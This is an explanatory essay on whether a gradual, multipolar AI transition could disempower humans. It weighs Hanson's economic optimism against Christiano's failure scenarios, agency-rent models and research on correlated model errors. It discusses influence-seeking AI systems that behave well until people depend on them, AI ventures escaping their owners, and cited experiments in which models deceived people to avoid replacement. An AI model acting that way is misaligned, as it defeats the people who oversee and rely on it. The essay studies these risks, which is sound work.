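# Whether a distributed, economy-wide AI transition would still be catastrophic

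## What do economists conclude if AI progress is spread across the economy?

People who study the future of AI have long disagreed about how very capable machines would arrive. Some expect a single AI project to get far ahead of everyone else within days or months and end up running the world. Others expect AI to improve through many small inventions in many firms and countries, until machines do most of the world's work and no owner or machine is far ahead of the rest. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is the best-known defender of the second view. He thinks that in such a world some AI-run businesses would go badly wrong, but humans as a group would still grow rich. Several of his critics now accept his account of how AI would arrive and dispute only his claim that humans would do well.

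### The terms

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes AI takeoff as the period in which AI goes from "a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one". In a local takeoff, nicknamed "foom", one project quickly grows from tiny to more powerful than the rest of the world. In a distributed transition, many firms and countries move to an AI-run economy together, and none gets far ahead.

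*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on how many superintelligent machines to expect, calls an outcome unipolar if one of them shapes the future and multipolar if several do, whether by cooperating or by fighting. Firms and states can be powers too, so more broadly, a multipolar world is one with many powerful actors, none of which can dominate the others. A local takeoff would lead to a unipolar world. A distributed transition starts out multipolar but may not stay that way, since firms merge and countries conquer their neighbours.

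An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its owners or users want. Disempowerment is a loss of human influence. It is relative when humans hold a shrinking share of influence, though they may live in great comfort, and absolute when they can no longer secure their own basic interests. Kulveit and colleagues introduced the phrase "gradual disempowerment" in 2025 for a loss that happens step by step. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques the idea, explains that they contrasted it with the sudden loss of control in older scenarios. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a sequence in which consequential authority is transferred to AI, human agency erodes, and the loss becomes permanent, possibly without a single decisive incident.

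### Hanson's argument

Hanson restated his position in early 2023, when ChatGPT had alarmed many people. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's point-by-point reply, quotes much of that restatement. Hanson made a similar case that April in his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023).

He thinks the world economy's doubling time has held fairly steady, lately at about fifteen years, because each innovation has typically been tiny compared with the whole economy. He expects AI to come the same way, from many organisations, with several similarly able competitors in each line of work.

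People already have imperfect control over those who act for them. Managers steal from shareholders, for example, and generals stage coups. Hanson writes of such failures that "competition between orgs keeps them tolerable", even though a large company or a government is in effect a superintelligence compared with any one person. AI agents might take a larger share for themselves than human managers do, but he expects that share to stay bearable.

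Hanson expects an AI-run venture to escape its owners occasionally. Most of the harm would fall on those owners and their customers, so they have good reason to test and monitor what they use. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. Because each venture is only a small part of the economy, he concludes that biological humans as a whole "would do fine".

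Suppose, for illustration, that the economy consists of a thousand equal ventures, each with a 1% chance of escaping its owners in a given year. On average, ten escape each year, taking 1% of the economy with them. If the escapes are independent, the chance of losing even thirty in one year is below one in a million. If the whole economy were instead a single venture with the same 1% chance of escape, the expected loss would be the same, but there would be a 1% chance each year of losing everything. Spreading AI across many ventures therefore leaves the average loss unchanged but nearly eliminates the chance of a catastrophic one.

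For losses to stay small in this example, the escapes must be more or less independent and must not accumulate. At 1% a year, about two-fifths of the original thousand ventures would be gone after fifty years, unless owners won some back or new ventures outgrew the lost ones. Hanson's comparison with coups and thieving managers makes accumulation look easy to avoid because human usurpers grow old and die, but it is less clear that an escaped AI venture would ever give anything back.

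Hanson uses "fine" to refer to wealth, which humans would draw from the assets they own for as long as others respect their property. He acknowledges that humans who can live comfortably "might no longer be at the center of running our civilization". He accepts considerable relative disempowerment but thinks absolute disempowerment is unlikely.

### What a local takeoff would require

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's fullest description of the rival scenario, from his book *The Age of Em*. In this scenario, a small team with an AI system finds a big improvement in the system's design, and the improvement helps it find more. Soon the team is better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources, innovating, or some mixture of the two. It takes over within days to months.

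In 2023 he listed what else would have to be true. The venture must keep its rivals from using the key innovation for as long as the explosion lasts. Its system must become far smarter than everyone else in almost every area that matters, and must manage the internal coordination problems caused by its sudden growth. It must be an agent with its own plans and goals, whereas most software is a tool. It must also turn out almost completely misaligned after testing as well aligned before the explosion, and nobody must notice in time, either because events move too fast or because the system hides its intentions.

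*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that a superintelligence could build its own economy from scratch and would coordinate itself easily. A commenter on the post objected that superintelligence comes only after one AI has pulled ahead of the others, so superintelligence can't explain why the owners missed the early growth. The objection seems right on that narrow point.

But giving up on local takeoff removes only part of Hanson's list. In a distributed transition, no venture has to keep a secret from the whole world or hold an empire together. AI systems spread across many firms might still be agents with their own goals, though, and might still behave well in tests and badly later.

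### A distributed transition can be very fast

Hanson forecasts abrupt change. In 2023 he wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition at some point in the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. AI is the most likely cause, partly because a fully automated factory could already double itself in a few months. Another such jump might follow within a year or two. With a doubling time of three months, the economy would grow sixteenfold in a year, which takes about sixty years at today's pace.

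The forecast goes back to Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. There he fitted 54 estimates of world output, reaching back to two million BC, with a series of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time: 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. He joined old and new modes with the formula

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

in which x and y are the output of the two modes and a sets how abruptly one replaces the other. A high value gives a sharp switch and a value near zero a long blend. Farming came out at 2.4. Industry came out at 0.094, a transition so drawn out that the world was still in the middle of it, which is how Hanson explains an actual doubling time of fifteen years when the fitted one is six.

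Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. The jump from the growth of animal brains to hunting was of similar size. If the next jump is also similar, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years under industry to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

Hanson's estimate rests on three past jumps, so its precision deserves little confidence. A simpler model in the same paper, which adds the growth modes together, gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about 0.05 to 4 years. The model Hanson prefers also puts the start of the next mode in 1976 or 1996. In the abstract to another version of the paper, he writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that he never gives a rule for when extrapolating from economic eras is legitimate.

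Hanson's forecast of when human-level AI will arrive has held up less well than his forecast of how fast change will follow. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he thought human-level AI was at least a century off, which was one of his reasons for advising people to wait before working on its risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. Hanson is the leading advocate of distributed progress, yet he expects people to live through changes that "would otherwise have taken thousands of years". That expectation matters more to the argument about control than the date or the exact doubling time.

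### Distributed, slow and safe are three different claims

Some of the confusion comes from using the word "slow" to describe both how long a change takes and how many people share in it. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has inherited the "gradualist torch" from Hanson. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) uses "fast takeoff" for a breakthrough within a small group and "slow takeoff" for a continuous acceleration across the economy or a large firm.

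His numerical test for a slow takeoff depends only on timing. World output must finish doubling over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Suppose growth speeds up by a constant percentage each year through Hanson's decade, from a fifteen-year doubling time to a three-month one. Output then completes a four-year doubling about five years in, and a one-year doubling about two years after that, so Hanson's transition counts as slow. It would not count as slow for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* reserved the term for takeoffs that last decades or centuries.

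A smooth transition might even be faster than a sudden one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that when progress is continuous, each generation of AI helps build the next, whereas in the sudden scenario nobody seriously applies AI to AI research until near the end.

"Slow" can also refer to what AI can do or to how widely people use it, and these can advance at different rates. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

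The speed of AI development and the number of powers vary independently. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* attributes to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo a scenario in which AI develops without any sudden jump but one project still gets massively ahead. Among economists, Jones (2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*) expects growth to accelerate much more gradually than Hanson does. Table cells without a name show possibilities, not anyone's particular forecast.

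| Speed of the transition | One power ends up on top | Many powers remain |
|---|---|---|
| Days to months | Local takeoff, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has feared | Several projects take off within weeks of one another and stay level |
| Years to a decade | One project turns a small lead into a large one (Kokotajlo) | Hanson's forecast |
| Several decades | One firm or state slowly buys up or conquers the rest | Market growth that bottlenecks hold back (Jones) |

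Jones's work is a useful check on the idea that a slow transition would at least be safe. He expects delay because production is a chain of tasks, and the ones hardest to automate limit how fast output can grow. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the computer. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises one of his illustrative calculations, in which AI takes over all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by 19%. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that even the fastest scenario in a related paper by Jones has growth reaching only 13% a year by 2040, but itself forecasts at least 30%.

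Yet Jones writes that the weak links that slow the benefits "may actually speed up the risks", so he doesn't conclude that the world has decades of safety. He reasons that someone who breaks one link can do damage all along the chain, for example by using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Such an attacker doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to automate.

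Power can be spread evenly across an economy without humans holding any of it. For example, ten thousand evenly matched companies would make a distributed economy even if machines ran all of them for the machines' own purposes. *The Polarity Problem* argues that multipolar outcomes are likely to be safer than unipolar ones because humans are less likely to lose power in them. That may well be true, but a distributed transition could be safer than a local takeoff and still be very dangerous.

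So Hanson also relies on testing, liability and competition, because distribution alone is not enough. His critics doubt that these can make up the difference. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects humans to voluntarily hand over more and more power, even if every AI is aligned to its user, and thinks they would be unlikely to survive long after that. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who has led a team at Anthropic, told interviewer Robert Wiblin that he puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%.

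The critics see three routes from a distributed transition to catastrophe. Many AI systems could go wrong together because similar training gave them the same flaw, leaving too few sound ones to absorb the loss. Competition could favour the firms and states that drop human control soonest, even if each AI does exactly what its operator wants. And institutions that no longer need people's work, taxes or military service could stop serving them.

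## Would AI agents cost their owners more than human agents do?

When Hanson compares AI systems with managers and generals, he draws on the principal-agent problem, which economists have studied for about half a century. A principal gives a job to an agent who knows more about the work and has their own interests, and the problem is how to get the agent to act as the principal would wish. If AI agents behave much like human ones, this research gives a rough idea of how much their owners stand to lose.

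### Where agency rents come from

In a 1976 paper about managers and shareholders, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling described three costs of delegation: the principal spends money on monitoring, the agent spends money on showing good faith, and the principal still loses some value because the agent makes different decisions than the principal would have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies these costs to AI.

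Agency rent, a narrower idea, is what an agent gains beyond its necessary pay because the person it works for cannot see all it knows and does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a gold mine whose owner can't see whether the miner works hard. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good find from one-third to two-thirds. On a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the owner can expect only $1,000. If the owner offers $100 for a good find, the miner works hard and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

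That bonus includes the miner's rent. Suppose he needs about $33 to make hard work worthwhile, and working hard raises his chance of a bonus from one in three to two in three. The smallest bonus that would get him to work hard is then about $100. If he works hard, he collects it two times out of three, or about $67 on average. An owner who could watch him would pay about $33 for the same work, so the other $33 or so is agency rent.

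Competition among miners can remove this rent. If many equally good miners wanted the job, the owner could auction it, and they would bid up to about $33 for it. The rent remains if there are few miners or if they have no money to bid with.

Economists call this case hidden action, or moral hazard. Agents can also profit from hidden information about themselves or what they are selling, as when a used-car dealer knows a car is faulty but charges the price of a sound one.

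AI agents can be hard to supervise. Rauba and colleagues point out that an AI agent works from material its supervisor may never have seen, and that its behaviour depends on numerical parameters that people find very hard to interpret. The explanation an agent gives for a decision may also differ from the reasoning that produced it.

### Christiano's two-part story

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how humans could lose control of a world full of AI systems without any one system suddenly seizing power. It assumes that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its owner wants.

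The problem in the first part comes from measurement. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it works best for goals that people can score quickly. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should, because nobody can score the answer. Christiano draws the same distinction between reducing reported crime and preventing crime.

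He expects companies, police forces and legislatures to rely increasingly on systems that pursue measurable proxies for what people want. A police force that aimed to reduce complaints and make people feel safer would hide its failures and intimidate people who complain. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they tried to use the money to change the world, their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had succeeded.

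For a while people would notice bad measures and replace them. Eventually that job would become too complicated for humans, who would pass it to systems with measurable targets of their own. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while. Any state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

In the second part, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training because that is a good way to get influence. If people then give more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeker.

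Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. He thinks influence-seekers could be common because influence is useful for many goals, whereas the designers' intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, and a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it became sophisticated enough to fake it.

Early on, influence-seeking AI systems would make money for their owners and give sensible advice. Occasionally one would misbehave openly. For example, an automated company might take people's money and disappear. Once people depended on these systems so heavily that they could not recover from many failing together, the systems would have less reason to keep behaving well. People could also lose control quietly. Generals might one day give an order that the automated army ignores.

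None of this needs a local takeoff. Christiano thinks a messy, distributed world gives influence-seekers more openings once they exist.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied within weeks in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He took Christiano to be claiming that, as AI improved, rents and other agency losses would grow so large that people would be worse off than without it. He found nothing like that in the research on agency.

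He argued that agency losses plausibly grow roughly in proportion to the amount of activity. If people do twice as much with the help of agents, they get about twice the value, lose about twice as much to poor decisions and pay about twice the rent. More capable AI systems would then earn more for both themselves and their owners.

According to Hanson, economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden information and actions, noisy results, impatience, risk aversion, irreplaceable agents and agents who can easily coordinate with one another, but intelligence is not one of them. The standard models already assume that agents reason perfectly, and the agents' rents in these models are still typically modest.

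Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs ministers to run the kingdom. He suspects the child does better with abler ministers, or with a more capable pool to choose from.

*Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) gives a more everyday example. If the AI that schedules a taxi firm's cars stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it.

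The taxi firm would notice because passengers complain when no car comes. Christiano worries about work whose quality is hard to judge, such as advising an investor on how to do good with her money. Hanson's child king is closer to this case, since a child may not be able to tell good government from flattery.

Critics can also draw an objection from Hanson's list of what makes agents difficult. He says that smarter agents are no worse "all else equal", but AI agents may differ from human agents in more than intelligence. They could hide more of what they do, or coordinate more easily.

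Proportional scaling is also just an assumption. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) instead models personal AI agents whose owners grant them authority on a scale from zero to four. In this model, the risk of a harmful incident from each outside action rises with the square of the authority level, so it is sixteen times as high at level four as at level one. Neither assumption comes from measurements of AI agents at work, so it is hard to say which is closer to the truth.

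In his 2023 restatement, Hanson allowed for somewhat higher rents, acknowledging that humans would be slower and less competent than the AI systems they were trying to control, and culturally more distant from them. People distant from their leaders, such as the poor, typically pay higher rents already. Even so, he thought rents two or four times today's would be tolerable, because humans would still have a rich and growing future.

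### Who would punish a disloyal AI?

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong responded to the child monarch example by citing real child monarchs who were deposed. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, who became Richard III. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him.

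Armstrong argued that Hanson had looked only at economics, where courts and rivals usually punish an agent who goes too far. In politics these checks often fail, and agents have sometimes taken everything. So he thinks Hanson's argument depends on institutions that can detect and punish abuses by very powerful AI systems, and he doesn't think people can count on having them.

Hanson answered that a few examples hardly show that smarter agents cause larger problems on average, which seems fair. Advisers have overthrown many adult emperors too, so, as one commenter noted, the useful comparison is whether child rulers fell more often. Nobody in the exchange had the figures. But Armstrong needs only cases in which an agent becomes too strong to punish, whatever happens on average, and history has many of those.

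In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) acknowledge that most agency models assume someone can enforce contracts. They think this assumption is reasonable while AI systems are about as smart as humans, or if people can use powerful AI systems as enforcers. They add that people who found they could not enforce contracts with AI systems would promptly stop using them.

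It isn't clear that people would respond to early breaches by AI agents. A commenter suggested that they might tolerate small ones because the benefits were so large. Christiano's influence-seekers would also commit few breaches until enforcement no longer worked, so people would have little to notice beforehand.

Another commenter thought contracts were the wrong thing to worry about, since people give an AI system its motives by programming and training it rather than by promising to pay it. On that view, an owner's safety depends mostly on whether the training worked, and courts can't help much with that.

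### What the models leave out

Carlier and Davidson also looked for models of the situation that worries Christiano, in which the agent is much more capable than the principal. After extensive searching and conversations with contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that researchers could certainly build such models but mostly hadn't, because the questions they usually study don't require them. Economists who do study limited reasoning often model ordinary people dealing with a shrewd company, where the company is the principal.

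Hanson said that some models pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that these models show no huge extra rents. When a reader asked which ones, he linked to some search results and three papers. The reader reported that in each paper the agent was either less rational than the principal or equally limited.

Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Daniel Garrett, another economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, gave the example of someone who rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide, thinking that capturing it is the only way. If she has overlooked a chemical reaction that would also reduce carbon dioxide but indirectly kill everyone, she has given the system a reason to cause that reaction. Garrett said that economists pay little attention to such cases, perhaps because the conclusion is so immediate, and that their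 silence doesn't prove such things can't happen.

In a related reply to Hanson, Christiano said he thinks most economists would treat a more intelligent agent like a better-informed one, because an agent who can work out what its principal can't has, in effect, private information. Private information produces agency rents, so greater intelligence could produce them too. Hanson replied that only certain kinds of information cause problems, such as information about an agent's own ability and effort, and that he saw no reason smarter agents would have much more of that information.

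Christiano seems to have the better case here, at least for work that owners can't judge. A mine owner who can't tell effort from luck has to pay the miner a rent. An owner who can't tell a good plan from a persuasive one has much the same problem, and the wider the gap in ability between her and her agent, the more plans she won't be able to assess. Competing AI advisers might help her, as Hanson expects, provided they don't share the same faults or work together.

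Hanson rejected the complaint about assumptions, writing that every theory makes some and that critics could dismiss any field of research this way. He argued that people in ordinary life are often unaware of what their agents might do, so if the standard models left out important losses for that reason, economists would have had good reason to build better ones. He also objected that Carlier and Davidson had overstated his claim. He had said that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different, not that the research was strong evidence against very high rents.

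He is right about the burden of proof for very high rents. Nobody in this debate has produced a model in which an agent's intelligence alone ruins its principal. But there are only two papers on less capable principals, too few to give much reassurance or to settle whether AI agents would cost their owners more than human agents do.

### Ordinary rents may be enough

When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his story required extremely high rents, he said it didn't. Ordinary rents would gradually make AI systems rich, and humans would then share the world with a powerful competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Humans would lose their share of influence over the future, and perhaps much more if there were a conflict.

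The main loss therefore falls outside agency theory. As Carlier and Davidson explain, an employee might spend her wages on a gun and later shoot her employer. The shooting is very bad for the employer, but it isn't an agency rent, and no study of her wages would have predicted it. Economists can use agency theory to estimate how much AI systems might gain from their work, but not to predict what the systems would do with those gains.

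Hanson, baffled, told AI Impacts in 2019 that he had thought agency failure was the whole point of Christiano's essay. Christiano now seemed to be worried about a redistribution of wealth, which any large social change might bring. Hanson didn't see why AI should cause a larger or more sudden one.

His original reading was reasonable. In the essay, companies turn to extortion and theft, which doesn't sound like a world where people merely get rich more slowly than their machines. The researcher Ben Garfinkel also read the essay as predicting that life would get worse in absolute terms. He objected that since the Industrial Revolution, people have relied on more and more measurable targets and pursued them harder, while life has kept improving. That counts against the bleaker reading but has little bearing on the clarified version, in which humans may keep getting richer.

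The clarified version of the argument still requires AI systems to earn some rent, and it is uncertain whether they would. Carlier and Davidson first wrote that agents will inevitably get rents when their interests differ from the principal's and monitoring is imperfect. Wei Dai, a commenter, pointed to a standard model in which the agent gets none because the principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Carlier and Davidson then changed "will" to "could".

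They also note that AI systems are easy to copy, so competition among AI agents might be stiffer than among human ones, which would push rents down. Rents might not fall to zero, though. An owner who auctions a job can choose the bidder with the smallest incentive problem, but if all the bidders are copies of one system, they probably all have the same problem.

### How a modest rent becomes most of the world's wealth

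A calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how ordinary rents could add up. Humans own all the capital at the start, and capital returns 20% a year, compounded continuously. AI systems manage it and keep 10% of the return on human-held capital, all of which they save. Humans spend 20% of what they receive and save the rest.

For every $100 that humans own, the yearly return is $20. The AI systems keep $2 of it and humans receive $18, of which they spend $3.60 and save $14.40. Human wealth therefore grows at 14.4% a year. AI wealth grows at the full 20%, and the $2 on every $100 of human wealth comes on top. After t years the human share of all wealth is

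1 / [1 + (0.02/0.056) × (e^(0.056t) − 1)]

where 0.056 is the gap between the two growth rates. Humans hold about 58% of wealth after 20 years and 15% after 50. They are also about 1,300 times richer than when they started.

The result depends heavily on how much of the return the AI systems keep:

| Part of the return kept by AI systems | Human share after 20 years | Human share after 50 years | Human wealth after 50 years, as a multiple of the start |
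|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 94% | 75% | 2,800 |
| 10% | 58% | 15% | 1,300 |
| 20% | 36% | 5% | 600 |
| 40% | 16% | 0.7% | 120 |

If there are no rents and AI systems start with no wealth, the human share never falls, however much humans spend, because nobody else owns anything. Once AI systems have a small stake, human spending matters a great deal. In the 10% case, it accounts for 3.6 percentage points of the 5.6-point gap in growth rates, and rents account for the other 2.0. But even if humans spent nothing, their share would still fall to 37% after 50 years.

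If today's rents were 10%, the last two rows would cover the doubling and quadrupling that Hanson finds tolerable. In those rows humans end up 600 or 120 times richer, which supports Hanson, but they hold 5% or less of the world's wealth, which is what Christiano fears. Hanson and Christiano could therefore agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether to worry, because that depends on whether a smaller share of the world's wealth matters when humans are so much richer.

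How fast humans' share falls depends on the rate of return. At 5% a year, the fall would be four times slower, and humans would still hold 58% after 80 years. Hanson expects the economy to double every three months after the transition. If reinvested capital grew at that pace, humans' share would fall to 15% in less than four years.

### Could AI systems keep what they earn?

The calculation assumes that AI systems can hold wealth, in law or in practice. It also treats them as a single saver that never spends, loses or pays back anything. Real systems might save less, and they might not pool what they save.

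Hanson and Christiano agree that AI systems would get rich only through agency rents. Hanson compares AI systems to slaves. Most of what slaves earned beyond subsistence went to their owners, and he thinks most of the wealth AI produces could likewise go to its owners. Christiano thinks that without rents computers "just won't get rich", however clever they become.

An AI system may not need legal ownership to collect rent. Carlier and Davidson suggest that it could take its rent as computing power for its own purposes, or as influence over people. An AI system might also control an automated company in practice while a human owned it on paper. But many AI systems stop running when they finish a task, and they can't accumulate much if they can't carry anything forward.

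Recent research has found several reasons AI agents might cost their users money. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) reports that personal AI agents recommend more expensive options to users who seem wealthy, even when the user tells them not to. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) considers agents that charge by the amount of text they process. Whoever runs such an agent profits if it produces more text than necessary or secretly hands the work to a cheaper model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a smaller version of Christiano's measurement problem, in which an agent told to resolve customers' complaints quickly closes them without resolving them.

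In the first two cases the extra money would go to a shop or to the company behind the agent, and nothing suggests that the AI system would keep any of it. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) assumes this in its model. The client employs a wealth manager, who uses an AI system with no interests of its own, so any rent would go to the manager. These costs are real, but by themselves they would only move wealth from some humans to others.

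Other researchers think AI systems already show signs of having interests. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models deceived people or pursued goals that nobody had given them, for example when they learned that they would be replaced. They recommend the remedies economists use for people: better monitoring, tests that distinguish real loyalty from feigned loyalty, and rewards for honesty.

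Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all fail with agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and work at unprecedented speed and scale. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rejects incentive pay outright.

Whether incentives work on AI systems probably depends on whether the systems want anything, and so does whether they would accumulate wealth. The $100 bonus works on a miner because he wants the money. An AI system that wants nothing won't respond to a bonus and has no reason to build up a fortune. One that wants computing power or influence might respond, but each payment would add to what it holds. The hardest case for an owner is Christiano's influence-seeker, which hides that it wants influence and behaves perfectly for as long as good behaviour gets it more responsibility.

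## Could many separate AI systems fail together?

Hanson expects that when an AI-run venture escapes its owners, the rest of the economy will carry on and absorb the loss. The economy can do this if ventures fail for unrelated reasons. In a correlated failure, however, many systems go wrong together because they share a cause, such as similar training. Even a small chance of such a cause makes many simultaneous failures much more likely than they would be if each system failed independently.

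### The arithmetic

Suppose ten AI systems each have a 5% chance of failing in some situation. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. If there is also a 1% chance of something that makes all ten fail at once, such as a flaw in software they all use, the chance of total failure rises to about 1%, roughly a hundred billion times higher.

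Anyone who tested the systems one at a time would barely notice the change, because each system's failure rate rises only from 5% to just under 6%. Adding more systems doesn't help. Even with a hundred, the chance that all fail is still about 1%.

Suppose the thousand equal ventures each still have a 1% chance of escaping in a given year, but half of that risk comes from separate accidents and half from a shared flaw that would free every venture at once. Owners still lose about 1% of the economy a year on average, but they now face a 0.5% chance each year of losing all of it. Over fifty years, that adds up to about a 22% chance of total loss, compared with 39% if the whole economy were a single venture. Spreading AI across a thousand ventures therefore cuts the risk of total loss by less than half, whereas it would remove nearly all of that risk if failures were independent.

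Hanson reasonably replies that a shared flaw rarely appears everywhere at once. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, regulators grounded the whole fleet in 2019. Because every plane had the same design, two crashes were enough to alert the owners of all the others, and one repair could fix them all. The dangerous cases are those in which one event triggers the flaw everywhere, or in which nothing goes visibly wrong until it is too late to respond. Christiano's influence-seekers would fit both descriptions, because they behave well until people can no longer recover from many of them failing together.

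### Where shared causes come from

"Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study how this affects someone who applies to several lenders that each use a learned rule to decide. If five lenders each trained a rule on their own independent data, and each rule had a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting this applicant, all five would reject her about once in 3,000 cases.

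If the lenders train their rules on the same data, whether they all wrongly reject the same applicant depends on why the rules go wrong. If the error comes from randomness in training, retraining may produce a rule that judges her correctly, but retraining won't help if the data include nobody like her. Suppose she belongs to a group that makes up one person in a thousand. A random sample of a thousand people has a 37% chance of missing the group, and then every lender may turn her down, however many lenders there are. A sample ten times as large would miss the group only about once in 22,000 tries.

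Many firms adapt the same few base models, the large general-purpose systems on which more specialised products are built. Even developers of different base models have learned from one another. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, suggests three reasons why models from rival companies might make similar errors: they learn from much the same public internet text, go through similar training on human feedback, and use broadly the same architecture. He doesn't try to work out which matters most.

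Models also learn from text that other models produce, which can pass on unintended traits. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows three lines of models over ten generations. The starting model had learned from text about owls, but its successors learned only from numbers. In the first generation trained on numbers, 56% of test answers still matched a keyword screen for the owl trait. By the tenth generation, 21% did, compared with none of 300 answers from the original base model. The trait faded more slowly in the models' internal activity than in their answers. On a common scale, a probe of that activity gave scores between 0.47 and 0.58 when the score for the answers had dropped to 0.21. A fondness for owls is harmless, but someone checking the training numbers for signs of it would presumably have found nothing.

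### How alike are different models' mistakes?

Two accurate models will agree a lot even if they have nothing in common. If each is right 90% of the time, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. A standard measure of similarity therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

k = (observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

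If these two models actually match on 91% of questions, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A value of zero means they are no more alike than independent models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same band, using difficult multiple-choice questions. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary check suggested that switching to a different architecture might not eliminate it.

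The same team also tested AI judges. Hanson relies on owners to test and monitor their systems, and owners will increasingly use AI to do it. Nine models marked other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' actual accuracy. One judge, from the Qwen family, marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. An owner who uses a second AI to check the first may get much less protection than she thinks.

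Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On about 14,000 questions with four options each, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a harder set of 12,000 questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

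Being from the same company raised two models' agreement by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the first set. The team's regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed, though neither company had publicly described a link between them.

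Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which twenty firms each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from the twenty in the study, about 20% got none. Some of that agreement is desirable, since twenty perfect recruiters would all choose the same quarter and reject the other 75%. A more telling result is that models from different companies deviated from human ratings of the same CVs in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65 (1 would be a perfect match).

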